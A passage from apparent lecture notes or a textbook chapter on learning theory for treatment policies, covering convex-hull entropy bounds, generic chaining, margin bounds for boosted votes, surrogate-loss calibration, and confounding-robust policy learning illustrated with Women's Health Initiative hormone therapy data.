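where the h's are rules from the base class and the weights λ are non-negative and sum to one. If the base class has finite VC dimension, the hull together with the limits of its members is a VC-hull class. For the threshold rules "earned less than c", every average falls or stays level as earnings rise. Conversely, every such function with values between 0 and 1 is a limit of averages. The VC-hull class of the thresholds is therefore the class of all non-increasing functions from earnings to [0, 1].

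The office can use f as a lottery that gives an applicant with characteristics x a place with probability f(x). The lottery's value is λ₁V(h₁) + … + λ_T V(h_T), and its estimated value is the same weighted average of the rules' estimated values. Its estimation error is thus a weighted average of the rules' errors and cannot exceed the largest of them. The uniform deviation over the hull therefore equals the uniform deviation over the base class.

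The same argument applies to signed averages. For any sample and any signs,

(1/n) Σ σᵢ f(xᵢ) = Σ λ_j · (1/n) Σ σᵢ h_j(xᵢ) ≤ the largest signed average of a single rule.

Averaging therefore leaves the Rademacher complexity unchanged. *Greedy Convex Ensemble* (Nguyen, Ye and Bartlett, 2019) uses this fact to compare convex and linear combinations. Every regret bound for linear rules in the JTPA trial also holds for lotteries over linear rules. The weights must be restricted, because if they could be any numbers, doubling a function in the class would give another function in the class, and the Rademacher complexity would be infinite.

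Linearity also means that no lottery has a higher value than the best rule it contains. Lotteries become useful when the office faces a constraint. If one rule treats 5 per cent of applicants and another treats 20 per cent, a lottery that uses them with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 treats 10 per cent on average. Lotteries can also help when the objective is a worst case instead of an average. Non-increasing functions appear again as worst-case weights in the discussion of hidden confounding.

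### The entropy of a convex hull

Chaining over the hull directly requires its covering numbers. Suppose that the base class has an envelope of 1, meaning that no rule exceeds 1 in absolute value, and that N(ε) ≤ Cε^(−V) on every sample. Then the hull satisfies

log N(ε) ≤ K ε^(−2V/(V+2)),

where K depends only on C and V. Richard Dudley proved the first bound of this kind in 1987, and Keith Ball and Alain Pajor sharpened it in 1990. The covering number of the base class is a power of 1/ε, whereas for the hull the logarithm of the covering number is a power of 1/ε. The hull is therefore much larger, but the exponent always stays below 2, the value at which Dudley's integral diverges.

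We can approximate any average f by drawing k rules at random, choosing rule h_j with probability λ_j. For each applicant x, the share of the drawn rules that award a place has mean f(x) and variance at most 1/(4k). The expected squared distance between this equal-weight average and f is therefore at most 1/(4k), and at least one set of draws meets this bound. So f lies within 1/(2√k) of an equal-weight average of k rules, however many rules f combines. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Covering numbers of the convex hull* uses this argument to cover averages of a fixed number of rules.

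We can build a finite cover of the hull by replacing each rule with the nearest member of an ε-cover of the base class, then averaging k = 1/(4ε²) sampled members. If the ε-cover has ε^(−V) members, there are at most ε^(−Vk) different averages, so the entropy of the hull at radius 2ε is at most about V log(1/ε)/(4ε²). This bound is slightly too large for Dudley's integral to converge.

The sampling error is smaller when the sampled functions are short, so we choose a second radius δ > ε and write each rule as the nearest member of a coarse δ-cover plus a remainder of length at most δ. This splits f into an average of cover members and an average of remainders.

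- Only δ^(−V) coarse members exist, so a grid of weights covers their averages with entropy of about δ^(−V) log(1/ε).
- The remainders have length at most δ, so about δ²/ε² draws are enough, with entropy of about (δ²/ε²) log(1/ε).

The two amounts are equal when δ = ε^(2/(V+2)), and each is then ε^(−2V/(V+2)) log(1/ε). Repeating the split at a sequence of radii removes the logarithm. *Some Local Measures of Complexity of Convex Hulls and Generalization Bounds*, by Bousquet, Koltchinskii and Panchenko, gives a short proof that uses a similar split for Gaussian processes, but it leaves a logarithmic factor that the best known bound does not have.

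### Checking the exponent on half-lines

Threshold rules have covering numbers of order ε^(−2), so V = 2 and the theorem bounds the entropy of their convex hull by a constant times 1/ε. The hull consists of monotone functions, and rounding the probabilities gave a slightly weaker bound for these, (log n)/ε, in the discussion of chaining.

No smaller exponent is possible. Cut the ordered sample into m equal blocks, numbered j = 0, …, m − 1. Let the function equal j/m on the first half of block j, and either j/m or (j + 1)/m on the second half. All 2^m choices give monotone functions. Two functions that differ on at least a quarter of the blocks lie at least 0.35/m apart, and there is a set of more than 2^(0.18m) functions in which every pair differs on at least that many blocks. The entropy at a radius of order 1/m is therefore at least of order m.

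The exponent V is easily confused with the VC dimension. Haussler's bound gives covering numbers of order ε^(−2d) for a class of VC dimension d, so V is 2d and the hull's entropy exponent is 2d/(d + 1). Nguyen and colleagues used d in place of V when they restated an earlier theorem. For half-lines this would give an entropy of order ε^(−2/3), which the block construction rules out.

### Dudley's integral for the hull

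The integral of the square root of the entropy bound is

∫₀¹ √K ε^(−V/(V+2)) dε = √K (V + 2)/2.

Dudley's entropy integral is finite for every V, so the complexity of the hull shrinks like 1/√n. With V = 2d, the integral is √K (d + 1), where K also depends on d. If a class shatters d applicants, and each of them appears equally often in the sample, its rules have entropy of at least 0.13d at radius 1/4. The hull contains those rules, so K must grow at least in proportion to d, and the bound at least as fast as d^(3/2).

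The true complexity grows only as √d, because it is at most 27.5√(d/n), the bound for the base class. On the sample with d shattered applicants, it is at least about 0.4√(d/n), so √(d/n) is the right order in the worst case.

For monotone policies and 10,000 applicants, Dudley's integral with the entropy (log n)/ε gives a bound of 24√(log n / n) = 0.73. The exact complexity is about 0.008, the same as for thresholds and some 90 times smaller than this bound. The union bound of 0.043 for thresholds also holds for every monotone policy, even though the class has infinitely many members on a finite sample.

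### Generic chaining

Dudley's bound adds up the worst link at each level, though they might not all belong to any one policy's chain. Michel Talagrand's generic chaining sums the links along each chain and then takes the largest total.

To compare the two, replace the random signs with standard normal variables, which lowers the expected supremum by at most 20 per cent and may raise it. Divide the class T into cells, with a single cell at level 0 and at most 2^(2^n) cells at each level n ≥ 1, each level refining the one before. Write Aₙ(t) for the cell that contains the policy t at level n. Up to constant factors, Dudley's bound and the generic chaining bound are

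Dudley: the smallest value of Σₙ 2^(n/2) · max over t of diam(Aₙ(t)),

generic chaining: the smallest value of max over t of Σₙ 2^(n/2) · diam(Aₙ(t)),

where the smallest value is over all such sequences of partitions. Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem shows that the generic chaining bound is always within a constant factor of the true expected supremum of a Gaussian process.

A standard example shows how far apart the two bounds can be. Let e₁, e₂, … be perpendicular unit vectors, and let T contain the vectors e_k/√(1 + log k). The corresponding Gaussian variables are g_k/√(1 + log k), with independent standard normal g_k. The probability that any of them exceeds u is at most

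Σ exp(−u²(1 + log k)/2) = exp(−u²/2) Σ k^(−u²/2).

For u ≥ 2 the last sum is at most 1.65, and integrating the tail gives an expected supremum below 2.1. But any two of the first m vectors are at least √(2/(1 + log m)) apart, so the entropy at radius ε is at least of order 1/ε², which makes Dudley's integral infinite.

Generic chaining avoids the problem by putting vectors of similar length into the same cell. Let group l contain the vectors with k between 2^(2^l) and 2^(2^(l+1)), whose lengths are about 2^(−l/2). A partition can separate these vectors soon after level l. Until then, the cells around a vector in this group have diameters of about 2^(−l/2), so the vector's sum is about 2^(−l/2) · (1 + √2 + … + 2^(l/2)), which is at most a constant that does not depend on l. The early levels, before each group has its own cell, add a bounded amount. Dudley's sum instead multiplies the enormous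 number of very short vectors by the diameter of cells that contain longer ones.

### When Dudley's integral is loose

Dudley's integral can also be loose for convex hulls. In *Gaussian Width of Convex Sets via Integral Decompositions*, Pathak and Zhivotovskiy (2026) study the convex hull of the 2d vectors ±e₁, …, ±e_d. The expected supremum is the mean of the largest |g_i|, which is at most √(2 log 2d), but Dudley's integral is of order (log d)^(3/2). No set in d dimensions has a gap of larger order.

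The loss comes from averages of a few basis vectors. There are about (d/k)^k ways to choose k of them, and their equal-weight averages typically lie about √(2/k) apart. At radius 1/√k, the entropy is of order k log(d/k), so that level of the chain adds about √(log(d/k)). The number of such levels is proportional to log d, and most of them contribute order √(log d). But the value of an average never exceeds the largest value among its basis vectors, so the finer levels add nothing to the supremum.

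Pathak and Zhivotovskiy explain the gap with a statistical problem. Suppose we observe an unknown point of T plus normal noise of standard deviation σ and estimate it by the nearest point of T. If the true point is the origin, we observe only noise σg, and the estimate is its projection Π(σg) onto T. For a closed convex set that contains the origin, the expected supremum is exactly

½ ∫₀^∞ E‖Π(σg)‖² / σ² dσ.

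If T is also bounded and symmetric around the origin, Dudley's integral has the same order as this expression with the error in the numerator replaced by the minimax error over T, the smallest worst-case error any estimator can achieve. Dudley's bound is therefore loose if, over a wide range of noise levels, some points of T are much harder to estimate than the origin.

Liu (2025), in *Simple and Sharp Generalization Bounds via Lifting*, replaces covering numbers with a quantity that describes a typical policy instead of the whole class. Let μ be a probability distribution over policies, and consider all learners whose chosen policy Z has this distribution when we average over data sets. For a Gaussian process X, the largest expected value of X_Z that any of them can reach is, up to constants,

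∫₀^∞ √(I(σ)) dσ.

Here I(σ) is the smallest mutual information between Z and an approximation of Z that has the same distribution and a root-mean-square distance from Z of at most σ. Roughly, it measures the information needed to describe the chosen policy to within σ. A learner that usually ends up near the same policy has a small I(σ), so the formula localises without further argument.

Liu's proof uses Xavier Fernique's result that Dudley's integral gives the right order for stationary Gaussian processes, whose index set looks the same from every point. The vectors ±e₁, …, ±e_d form such a set, because swapping coordinates and signs carries any of them to any other. Their convex hull lacks this symmetry, so Liu replaces single policies with long sequences in which each policy appears with the frequency given by μ. Reordering turns any such sequence into any other, so the new process is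 stationary. The argument also gives a new proof of Talagrand's majorizing measure theorem. An internal OpenAI model used a consequence of Liu's result as a main ingredient in a short proof of the Bernoulli theorem, which is the counterpart of Talagrand's theorem for random signs.

### Votes can fit any data

Boosted rules are usually votes, which give a place to everyone with f(x) ≥ ½ and nobody else. The value of a vote is not an average of the values of its rules, so the exact results for lotteries do not apply.

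If the base class contains only thresholds in one direction, a weighted vote is again a threshold, because its average f is non-increasing. If the class contains rules in both directions, such as "earned at least a" and "earned at most b", a majority vote can treat exactly the members of any chosen group. Suppose 10,000 applicants all have different earnings. For each person in the chosen group, the vote includes the rules "earned at least as much as this person" and "earned at most as much as this person". The two rules give that person two votes and everyone else one. Each rule has a weight of 1/20,001, and the remaining weight is divided suitably between "treat everyone" and "treat no one". Then each person in the group gets 50.0025 per cent of the vote and each of the others gets 49.9975 per cent.

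Votes of one-variable rules can therefore produce any allocation, so their VC dimension is infinite. Nguyen and colleagues prove the corresponding result for linear rules, using points spaced around a circle, where a straight line can separate any one point from the rest. In the earlier example of a training course with no effect, a learner could choose the vote that matches the lottery for everyone who found work and contradicts it for everyone else. The estimated gain would then be the highest possible, as if the course raised employment from 50 to 100 per cent.

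### Margin bounds

Weighted votes that fit arbitrary labels do so with tiny majorities. Margin bounds therefore give a guarantee only for votes that have large majorities on most of the sample.

The first step is to turn policy learning into classification. Kitagawa, Sakaguchi and Tetenov (2021), in *Constrained Classification and Policy Learning*, label each case with the action its outcome favours, which is the recorded action if the outcome is positive and the opposite action if it is negative. They weight the case by the size of the outcome divided by the propensity of the recorded action. Suppose outcomes are earnings relative to the average, in thousands of dollars. An applicant who had a 2/3 chance of a place, got one and earned 3 below average is labelled "no place" with a weight of 4.5. The policy with the highest estimated value is the one with the smallest total weight of cases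 where its action differs from the label.

Let y be the label, +1 or −1, and let F(x) = 2f(x) − 1, the share of votes for a place minus the share against. The margin of a case is yF(x). It is positive if the vote agrees with the label, and it equals 1 if the vote is unanimous. Fix a number θ between 0 and 1, and consider a loss that is 1 for margins below zero, 0 for margins above θ, and falls in a straight line between them. This loss is never smaller than the error of the vote, and it changes with slope at most 1/θ. By the contraction lemma, its Rademacher complexity is at most 1/θ times that of the functions F, which in turn equals that of the base rules coded +1 and −1. With unweighted cases and probability at least 1 − δ, every vote satisfies

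P(vote contradicts the label) ≤ share of the sample with margin at most θ + (2/θ) R_n⁺ + √(log(1/δ)/(2n)).

If the cases have weights of at most B, the last two terms are B times as large. The bound does not depend on the number of rules in the vote. Nguyen and colleagues prove similar guarantees, of order √(p/n), for smooth losses such as the logistic loss. Here p is the pseudodimension of the base models, which extends the VC dimension to real-valued functions.

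With 10,000 cases, trees that split once on one of ten covariates produce about 200,000 labellings, so R_n⁺ is at most 0.049.

| Margin θ | Complexity term (2/θ)R_n⁺ |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.1 | 0.99 |
| 1/20,001 (the vote that fits any data) | about 2,000 |

If 5 per cent of cases have a margin of at most 0.5, the bound guarantees an error rate of at most 26 per cent at 95 per cent confidence. For the vote that fits any data, the bound guarantees nothing, as it should.

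The margin bound is the same for all votes with the same margins, even if one of them uses only a few distinct rules. *Complexities of convex combinations and bounding the generalization error in classification* refines it by counting the balls of radius ε needed to cover the rules in a particular vote. If N balls are needed, the entropy estimate for the vote is, up to constants, the smaller of N log(1/ε) and ε^(−2V/(V+2)). A vote of a thousand nearly identical trees therefore gets about the same estimate as a vote of a few trees.

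### How fast regularised boosting converges

Minimising the number of wrong decisions is computationally hard, so boosting minimises a surrogate loss that is easier to handle. The original boosting algorithm, AdaBoost, uses the exponential loss exp(−yF). Regularised boosting also limits or penalises the total weight of the rules.

Gilles Blanchard, Gábor Lugosi and Nicolas Vayatis studied this method in 2003. They assumed that the function with the lowest expected surrogate loss belongs to a scaled copy of the hull. The error rate of the vote then approaches that of the best conceivable rule at a rate of

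n^(−(V+2)/(4(V+1))),

where V is the covering exponent of the base class.

The entropy of the hull is useful here because the argument localises, looking only at functions near the best one. A small ball inside the hull is not the hull of a small part of the base class, so the exact result about averages does not apply to it. Dudley's integral from 0 to δ does apply, and it shows that errors within distance δ of the best function are of order δ^(2/(V+2))/√n. For suitable losses, a function whose surrogate loss is r above the minimum lies within a distance of order √r of the best one. The excess loss r of the learned function therefore satisfies r ≤ constant · r^(1/(V+2))/√n, which gives r of order n^(−(V+2)/(2(V+1))). Bousquet and colleagues derive the same exponent, up to logarithms, for learning a noiseless function in the hull. An inequality due to Tong Zhang then bounds the excess error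 rate by a constant times √r, so the exponent for the error rate is half as large.

Each split in a tree has a threshold that adds 2 to V, so the rates for boosted trees are as follows.

| Depth of each tree | V | Entropy of the hull | Excess surrogate loss | Excess error rate | Cases needed to halve the excess error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | ε^(−1) | n^(−2/3) | n^(−1/3) | 8 times as many |
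| 2 | 6 | ε^(−3/2) | n^(−4/7) | n^(−2/7) | 11 times as many |
| 3 | 14 | ε^(−7/4) | n^(−8/15) | n^(−4/15) | 13 times as many |

The number of covariates affects only the constants, and the exponent never falls below 1/4. These rates are slower than the 1/√n rate for a fixed class of finite VC dimension, but they apply to the distance from the best conceivable rule. If few people have effects near zero, the rates improve, as they do for linear rules under the margin condition.

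### Surrogate losses in restricted classes

Going from surrogate loss to error rate requires a classification-calibrated loss, meaning that, for people with given characteristics, the value of F with the lowest expected loss always has the right sign. The exponential, logistic, quadratic and hinge losses are all calibrated. Having the best conceivable rule in the class is sufficient, but Hanneke and Yang (2012), in *Surrogate Losses in Passive and Active Learning*, warn that it is often a very strong assumption that the class contains the surrogate's minimiser. With the quadratic loss and a parametric family of functions, for example, the true probabilities must essentially belong to a parametric family too.

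An office that restricts its rules for legal or practical reasons has no reason to make this assumption. Kitagawa and colleagues therefore ask which surrogate losses still lead to the best rule within a restricted class. Among the common losses, only the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − yF), does so for every population.

The reason is that a restricted class forces the office to trade mistakes in one group against mistakes in another. Suppose a place is the right decision for a share η of a group. Giving the whole group the wrong decision adds |2η − 1| errors per person. With a surrogate loss, the lowest loss with the wrong sign is 1, at F = 0, so the added loss is 1 minus the lowest loss with the right sign. This equals |2η − 1| for the hinge loss, 1 − 2√(η(1 − η)) for the exponential loss and (2η − 1)² for the quadratic loss. The exponential and quadratic losses therefore give too little weight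 to mistakes in groups with η near ½.

Kitagawa and colleagues illustrate the problem with three groups and a rule that must be monotone. In a similar case, low-need applicants are 20 per cent of the total and have η = 0.9, middle-need applicants are 60 per cent with η = 0.3, and high-need applicants are 20 per cent with η = 0.8. The law allows the office to admit a group only if it also admits every group with higher need, so the office must either refuse the low-need group or admit the middle group as well.

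| Loss | Cost of refusing the low-need group | Cost of admitting the middle group | Who gets a place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong decisions | 0.16 | 0.24 | High-need group only |
| Hinge | 0.16 | 0.24 | High-need group only |
| Exponential | 0.08 | 0.05 | Everyone |
| Quadratic | 0.13 | 0.10 | Everyone |

The exponential and quadratic losses lead to the wrong rule no matter how much data the office collects. The same is true in policy learning, where the cases are weighted. This creates a difficulty for boosting, because XGBoost relies on the second derivative of the loss, and the hinge loss has a second derivative of zero everywhere except at 1, where it has a kink. *Boosting Algorithms for Estimating Optimal Individualized Treatment Rules* uses smooth losses instead, such as a weighted quadratic loss. Smooth losses may do little harm with a large vote of trees, which can come close to the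 best conceivable rule, but they can do harm if the office then restricts who is treated.

Even the hinge loss is safe only if F can take any values with the permitted signs, or if the functions satisfy two conditions. First, for every level t, the office must be allowed to treat the group with F(x) ≥ t. Second, for every group the office may treat, the class must contain the function that is +1 on the group and −1 outside it. Monotone functions with values between −1 and 1 meet both conditions, even with several covariates. Minimising the hinge loss over them is a linear programme, which is far easier than the mixed-integer search Kitagawa and Tetenov used for linear rules. Increasing straight lines fail the second condition, and they lead to a suboptimal rule in the three-group example of Kitagawa and colleagues.

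With monotone functions, the hinge loss must also be minimized exactly. Suppose that half of the applicants have low need and should all get a place, and the other half have high need and should not. The best monotone rules give a place to everyone or to no one, and they are wrong for half of the applicants. The lowest hinge loss of a monotone function is 1, which every constant function attains. The function that is −0.01 for low need and +0.01 for high need has a hinge loss of 1.01, but it makes the wrong decision for every applicant.

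## Treatment rules that allow for hidden confounding

Every guarantee so far assumes unconfoundedness, which records of real decisions rarely satisfy exactly. A doctor may prescribe a drug mainly to patients who look fit, and if the data don't record how fit they looked, the drug will seem to work better than it does. A factor like this, which affects both the action and the outcome but is missing from the data, is a hidden confounder. A larger sample does not remove this bias, because uniform convergence brings each policy's average score close to its expected score, and with a hidden confounder the expected score is not the policy's value.

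Hormone replacement therapy is a well-known example. Observational studies had suggested that it protects women against coronary heart disease, and doctors increasingly prescribed it for prevention. The Women's Health Initiative (WHI), a large American research programme, then ran an observational study and a randomised trial in parallel. In the observational study, women on hormones had 40 to 50 per cent less heart disease. In the trial, they had more, and the researchers stopped the hormone arm early because the overall risks exceeded the benefits. Many researchers attribute the contradiction to lifestyle, since women who chose hormones also tended to exercise more and eat better.

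Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Confounding-Robust Policy Improvement*, develop a method that tolerates a limited amount of hidden confounding. It seeks a policy that improves on current practice under any confounding within that limit.

### Limiting what the records can hide

The nominal propensity ẽ is the probability of an action given the recorded characteristics x, which an analyst can estimate. The true propensity e also depends on the outcome the person would have under that action. Nobody can estimate it, because that outcome is missing for everyone who received a different action. The marginal sensitivity model, which the statistician Zhiqiang Tan introduced in 2006, limits the gap between the two through their odds:

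1/Γ ≤ [e/(1 − e)] / [ẽ/(1 − ẽ)] ≤ Γ.

The analyst chooses the sensitivity parameter Γ. Γ = 1 means unconfoundedness, and an infinite Γ means no restriction. With Γ = 1.5, a patient with a nominal propensity of 0.5 can have a true propensity anywhere between 0.4 and 0.6.

The model translates directly into limits on the inverse-propensity weight W = 1/e. Since 1/e − 1 is the inverse of the odds, W must lie between

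a = 1 + (1/ẽ − 1)/Γ and b = 1 + Γ(1/ẽ − 1).

For ẽ = 0.5 and Γ = 1.5, the limits a and b are 1.67 and 2.5. More data can make the estimate of ẽ more precise, but it does not narrow the interval between a and b.

### Worst-case regret against a baseline

Kallus and Zhou treat outcomes as losses, such as high blood pressure, so a lower value is better. They compare each policy π with a baseline policy π₀, usually the current standard of care. The baseline regret is V(π) − V(π₀), which is negative when π improves on the baseline. Regret in the earlier sections instead compares a policy with the best one in its class.

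For a person who received action t, let

r = (π(t|x) − π₀(t|x)) · y,

where π(t|x) is the probability that the policy chooses t. The estimated baseline regret is the weighted average of r among the people who received t, added up over the actions. Kallus and Zhou take the largest value this estimate can reach when every weight varies freely between its own a and b, and choose the policy for which that largest value is smallest.

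Using a weighted average, which divides by the total weight, matters more here than it does without confounding. The true weights must average to one over the population, counting people who received other actions as zero, so a confounder cannot raise all the weights by the same factor. Without the division, the method would protect against that impossible case.

Suppose eight patients each had a nominal propensity of one half. The blood pressure of the four treated patients changed by −6, −3, 0 and 5 points, and that of the four untreated patients by 6, 3, 0 and −5. We compare treating everyone with a baseline of treating no one. With equal weights, the treated average is −1 and the untreated average is 1, so the estimated baseline regret is −2. With Γ = 1.5, the worst case gives the treated patients with changes of 0 and 5 a weight of 2.5 and the other two a weight of 1.67, which raises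 the treated average to −0.3. It similarly lowers the untreated average to 0.3, so the worst-case regret is −0.6.

| Γ | Worst-case baseline regret of treating everyone |
|---|---|
| 1 | −2 |
| 1.5 | −0.6 |
| 1.8 | 0 |
| 2 | +0.4 |

Above Γ = 1.8 the method would keep the baseline. If the policy class contains the baseline, the learned policy's worst-case estimated regret is never positive, because the baseline has zero regret under any weights.

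### Why the worst-case weights are monotone

The analysis has to show that the worst-case estimate is close to its population counterpart for every policy at once. This can't be done by proving uniform convergence over all policies and all permitted weights, because that convergence fails. One permitted weight function equals b at the sampled patients to whom the worst case gives the higher weight, and a everywhere else. In the sample, this function produces the worst-case estimate. In a population with continuous characteristics, the sampled points have probability zero, so the function equals a with probability one. In the example, the treated average would be −0.3 in the sample and −1 in the population, and the gap would remain at any sample size.

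Only the weights that are worst for some policy matter, and linear programming shows that these have a simple form. The weights appear in both the numerator and the denominator of the estimate, but multiplying them all by a common factor ψ, so that they add up to one, gives the linear programme of maximising Σ rᵢwᵢ subject to Σ wᵢ = 1 and ψaᵢ ≤ wᵢ ≤ ψbᵢ.

The dual programme minimises a single number λ, with one extra variable for each lower limit and one for each upper limit. A weight cannot sit at both of its limits, so by complementary slackness at most one of the two variables for each person is positive. The one for the upper limit equals max(rᵢ − λ, 0), and the one for the lower limit equals max(λ − rᵢ, 0). Everyone with r above λ therefore gets the weight b, and everyone with r below λ gets the weight a. The optimal λ is the worst-case average itself, and it solves

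Σ bᵢ max(rᵢ − λ, 0) = Σ aᵢ max(λ − rᵢ, 0).

For the treated patients above, λ = −0.3 makes both sides equal to 14. A computer can find the worst case just by sorting the values of r and trying the possible cut-offs.

The worst-case weight thus has the form W = a + u(r)(b − a), where u is a non-decreasing function with values between 0 and 1. The index r combines the outcome with how much the policy changes this person's chances of the action. Kallus and Zhou prove the same result for a less pessimistic variant, which also limits how far the weights are, on average, from their nominal values.

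### Chaining over weights and policies

Monotone functions are too rich a class for the usual VC bounds on real-valued functions. Given any number of points on a line, with levels that rise from left to right, a monotone function can pass just above or just below each level, in any combination. But the monotone functions with values between 0 and 1 form the VC-hull class of the half-lines, so their entropy integral is finite by the convex-hull theorem.

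In their appendix, Kallus and Zhou use symmetrisation and Pollard's version of Dudley's bound to derive a tail bound from this. If J is 9 times the entropy integral, the largest signed average exceeds J√(log(5/δ)/n) with probability at most δ, and symmetrisation doubles this threshold for the deviation itself.

For monotone functions they use the entropy bound (1/ε) log(1/ε). Substituting ε = exp(−s) gives

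∫₀¹ √((1/ε) log(1/ε)) dε = ∫₀^∞ √s exp(−s/2) ds = √(2π) ≈ 2.51.

At 95 per cent confidence, the largest deviation is then at most 97/√n. For one fixed policy, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality gives a much tighter bound of 1.36/√n. It applies because the largest deviation over monotone functions of r equals the largest deviation over half-lines, which is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance between the sample distribution of r and the true one.

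The functions for the policies are f = (π(t|x) − 1/m)·y, where m is the number of actions and outcomes lie between −B and B. Kallus and Zhou allow policies to assign probabilities to actions, and assume only that the sets on which a policy exceeds a given level have a finite VC dimension v. With v as the covering exponent, the convex-hull theorem gives an entropy integral of (v + 2)√K/2, where K is the theorem's constant.

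The weights need a joint bound because the index r changes with the policy. Dudley showed in 1987 that applying a monotone function to the members of a class adds no essentially new level sets, because if u(r) exceeds a level, then r exceeds some other level. The combined class therefore has an entropy bound of the same form with its own dimension, but Kallus and Zhou don't give a value for that dimension.

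Finally, the regret multiplies f by W. They write the product as a difference of squares,

fW = ¼(f + W)² − ¼(f − W)²,

and use the contraction lemma to remove the squares. The convexity of the Orlicz function then splits the supremum over a sum into one supremum over policies and one over weights, each with its own entropy integral. The denominators, one for each action, add terms of the monotone kind.

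### The two guarantees in numbers

The improvement guarantee concerns the learned policy's true performance. Suppose every true propensity is at least ν, and the analyst has chosen Γ large enough. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true baseline regret of the learned policy is at most

its worst-case estimate + (1/ν)(BK_Π + 3) √(2 log(max(8m, 20)/δ) / n),

where K_Π depends only on v. The proof never has to cover the weights. The true weights are a single function, although an unknown one, and the worst-case estimate is at least as large as the estimate that uses them. If the policy class contains the baseline, the learned policy can therefore be worse than the baseline only by the last term, however the hidden confounder works within the limit.

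Tracking the constants through the proof gives K_Π = 1 + 4.5√K(v + 2). For linear rules on two variables, v is 3. With K = 1, ν = 0.1, B = 1, two actions and 95 per cent confidence, the last term is 917/√n, which falls below 1 at about 840,000 cases.

The uniform bound is more ambitious. It says that the method comes close to the best worst-case regret any policy in the class could achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the worst-case estimate of every policy lies within

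36 (12 + 1/ν) (BK_Π + (1/ν)(Γ − 1/Γ)(K_Π + B + m)) √(log(15m/δ) / n)

of its population counterpart. Take Γ = 1.5, ν = 0.1, B = 1, m = 2 and 95 per cent confidence, and set K_Π to 1.

- The factor in front is 36 × 22 = 792.
- The bracket is 1 + 8.33 × 4 = 34.3.
- The square root is 2.53/√n.

The product is about 68,800/√n, which falls below 1 only at about 4.7 billion observations. Even a bound of 1 is not very informative, because baseline regret cannot exceed 2 when outcomes lie between −1 and 1. A margin of 0.1 would take about 470 billion observations. Setting K_Π to 1 is also generous, since K_Π is a multiple of √K(v + 2). The theorem establishes that the error shrinks like 1/√n, but it does not give a margin that an analyst could use.

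Much of the required sample size comes from allowing for confounding. With Γ = 1, the bracket shrinks from 34.3 to 1, and 4 million observations are enough.

Most of the remaining looseness in the theorem's bound comes from the method of proof. The equation for λ allows a shorter proof, because it replaces the class of monotone functions with one number between −1 and 1. For a given policy and action, let G(λ) be the expectation of b·max(r − λ, 0) − a·max(λ − r, 0), counting people with other actions as zero. The worst-case average is the point where G crosses zero, and G falls at a rate of at least 1/Γ. If the sample version of G differs from G by at most s at every λ, the crossing point moves by at most Γs. A union bound over the labellings and a grid of about 2,000 values of λ then covers all linear rules on two variables. With a million cases, known nominal propensities and otherwise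 the same numbers, every worst-case estimate is within about 0.5 of its population counterpart, whereas the theorem's bound is 69.

In practice the analyst must also estimate the nominal propensities. This adds an error of up to 2B(Γ + 1/Γ) times the average error in the inverse propensities, or 4.3 times in the example. Doubly robust scores would multiply the propensity error by the error of an outcome model, but this method has no outcome model, so the bound converges slowly if the propensity estimate does.

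### Errors in the proof

Several details in the paper are inconsistent or wrong, and most of them affect only constants.

| Detail | Correction | Effect on the bound |
|---|---|---|
| The bounds for deviations repeat those for signed sums | Symmetrisation doubles them | Factor of 2 |
| The bound for monotone functions contains log(1/δ) | It should be log(5/δ) | Factor of 1.24 at 95 per cent confidence |
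| The VC dimension v serves as the covering exponent | The exponent is 2v, so the integral is √K(v + 1) | Factor below 2 |
| The theorem has 36, but the last line of its proof has 18 | 36 is the safer figure | Factor of 2 |

With 18, the uniform bound would still need 1.2 billion observations to fall below 1.

Other errors change how the bound depends on the outcomes and weights. Halving every outcome should halve the bound, but two terms in the bracket lack the factor B, so the formula is safe only after rescaling outcomes to lie between −1 and 1. The step that removes the squares also omits a factor for the range of the weights. This step uses 2 as the upper limit for f plus the varying part of the weight, but that sum can reach 8 when ν = 0.1 and Γ = 1.5. Correcting this makes the bound about 2.6 times as large and makes it grow faster with Γ.

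The assumption on the policy class is also too weak for the proof, because the index r multiplies the policy by the outcome, and the product can have more complex level sets than the policy. For example, monotone policies satisfy the assumption with v = 1 for a single action. But if the i-th patient has the outcome 1/i, the sets on which y(π(x) − ½) exceeds a small level can pick out any subset of the patients, so the class of these products has infinite dimension. The index does have finite dimension for the classes Kallus and Zhou use, which are linear rules, logistic rules and trees of fixed depth.

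The 1/√n rate still holds for these classes. The distance between two products fW of a policy f and a weight W is at most a constant times the distance between the policies plus a constant times the distance between the weights. Combining a cover of the policies with a cover of the weights therefore gives a cover of the products, so the entropy of the products is at most the sum of the other two entropies.

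### Hormone therapy

Kallus and Zhou used the WHI data to learn policies from 48,458 women in the confounded observational study and test them on 13,594 women in a randomised trial of the same treatment. They used complete cases only. The treatment was combined oestrogen and progestin, and the baseline was to treat no one. The outcome was systolic blood pressure, minus a bonus for treated women that represents other benefits such as relief from menopausal symptoms. They varied this artificial bonus to see how the method behaves when treatment is more or less attractive.

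The table shows the baseline regret in the trial for four sizes of the bonus. Negative numbers are improvements over treating no one.

| Bonus | Γ = 1.05 | Γ = 1.11 | Γ = 1.15 | Γ = 1.20 | Γ = 1.25 | Γ = 1.35 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.71 | +0.33 | −0.16 | −0.45 | −0.04 | +0.11 | +0.11 |
| 0.93 | +0.24 | +0.25 | −0.21 | −0.47 | −0.13 | +0.08 |
| 1.21 | +0.08 | +0.02 | +0.48 | +0.14 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
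| 1.50 | −0.37 | −0.37 | −0.32 | −0.30 | +0.02 | +0.03 |

With a bonus of 0.93, policies that assumed unconfoundedness did harm in the trial, and so did the robust policies with Γ close to 1. The robust policies improved on the baseline for Γ between about 1.15 and 1.25. When the bonus was large, treating most women was beneficial, and overly cautious policies missed gains that simpler methods achieved. Where the robust policies brought moderate improvements, they tended to treat younger women, which agrees with the medical view that hormones are riskier for older women.

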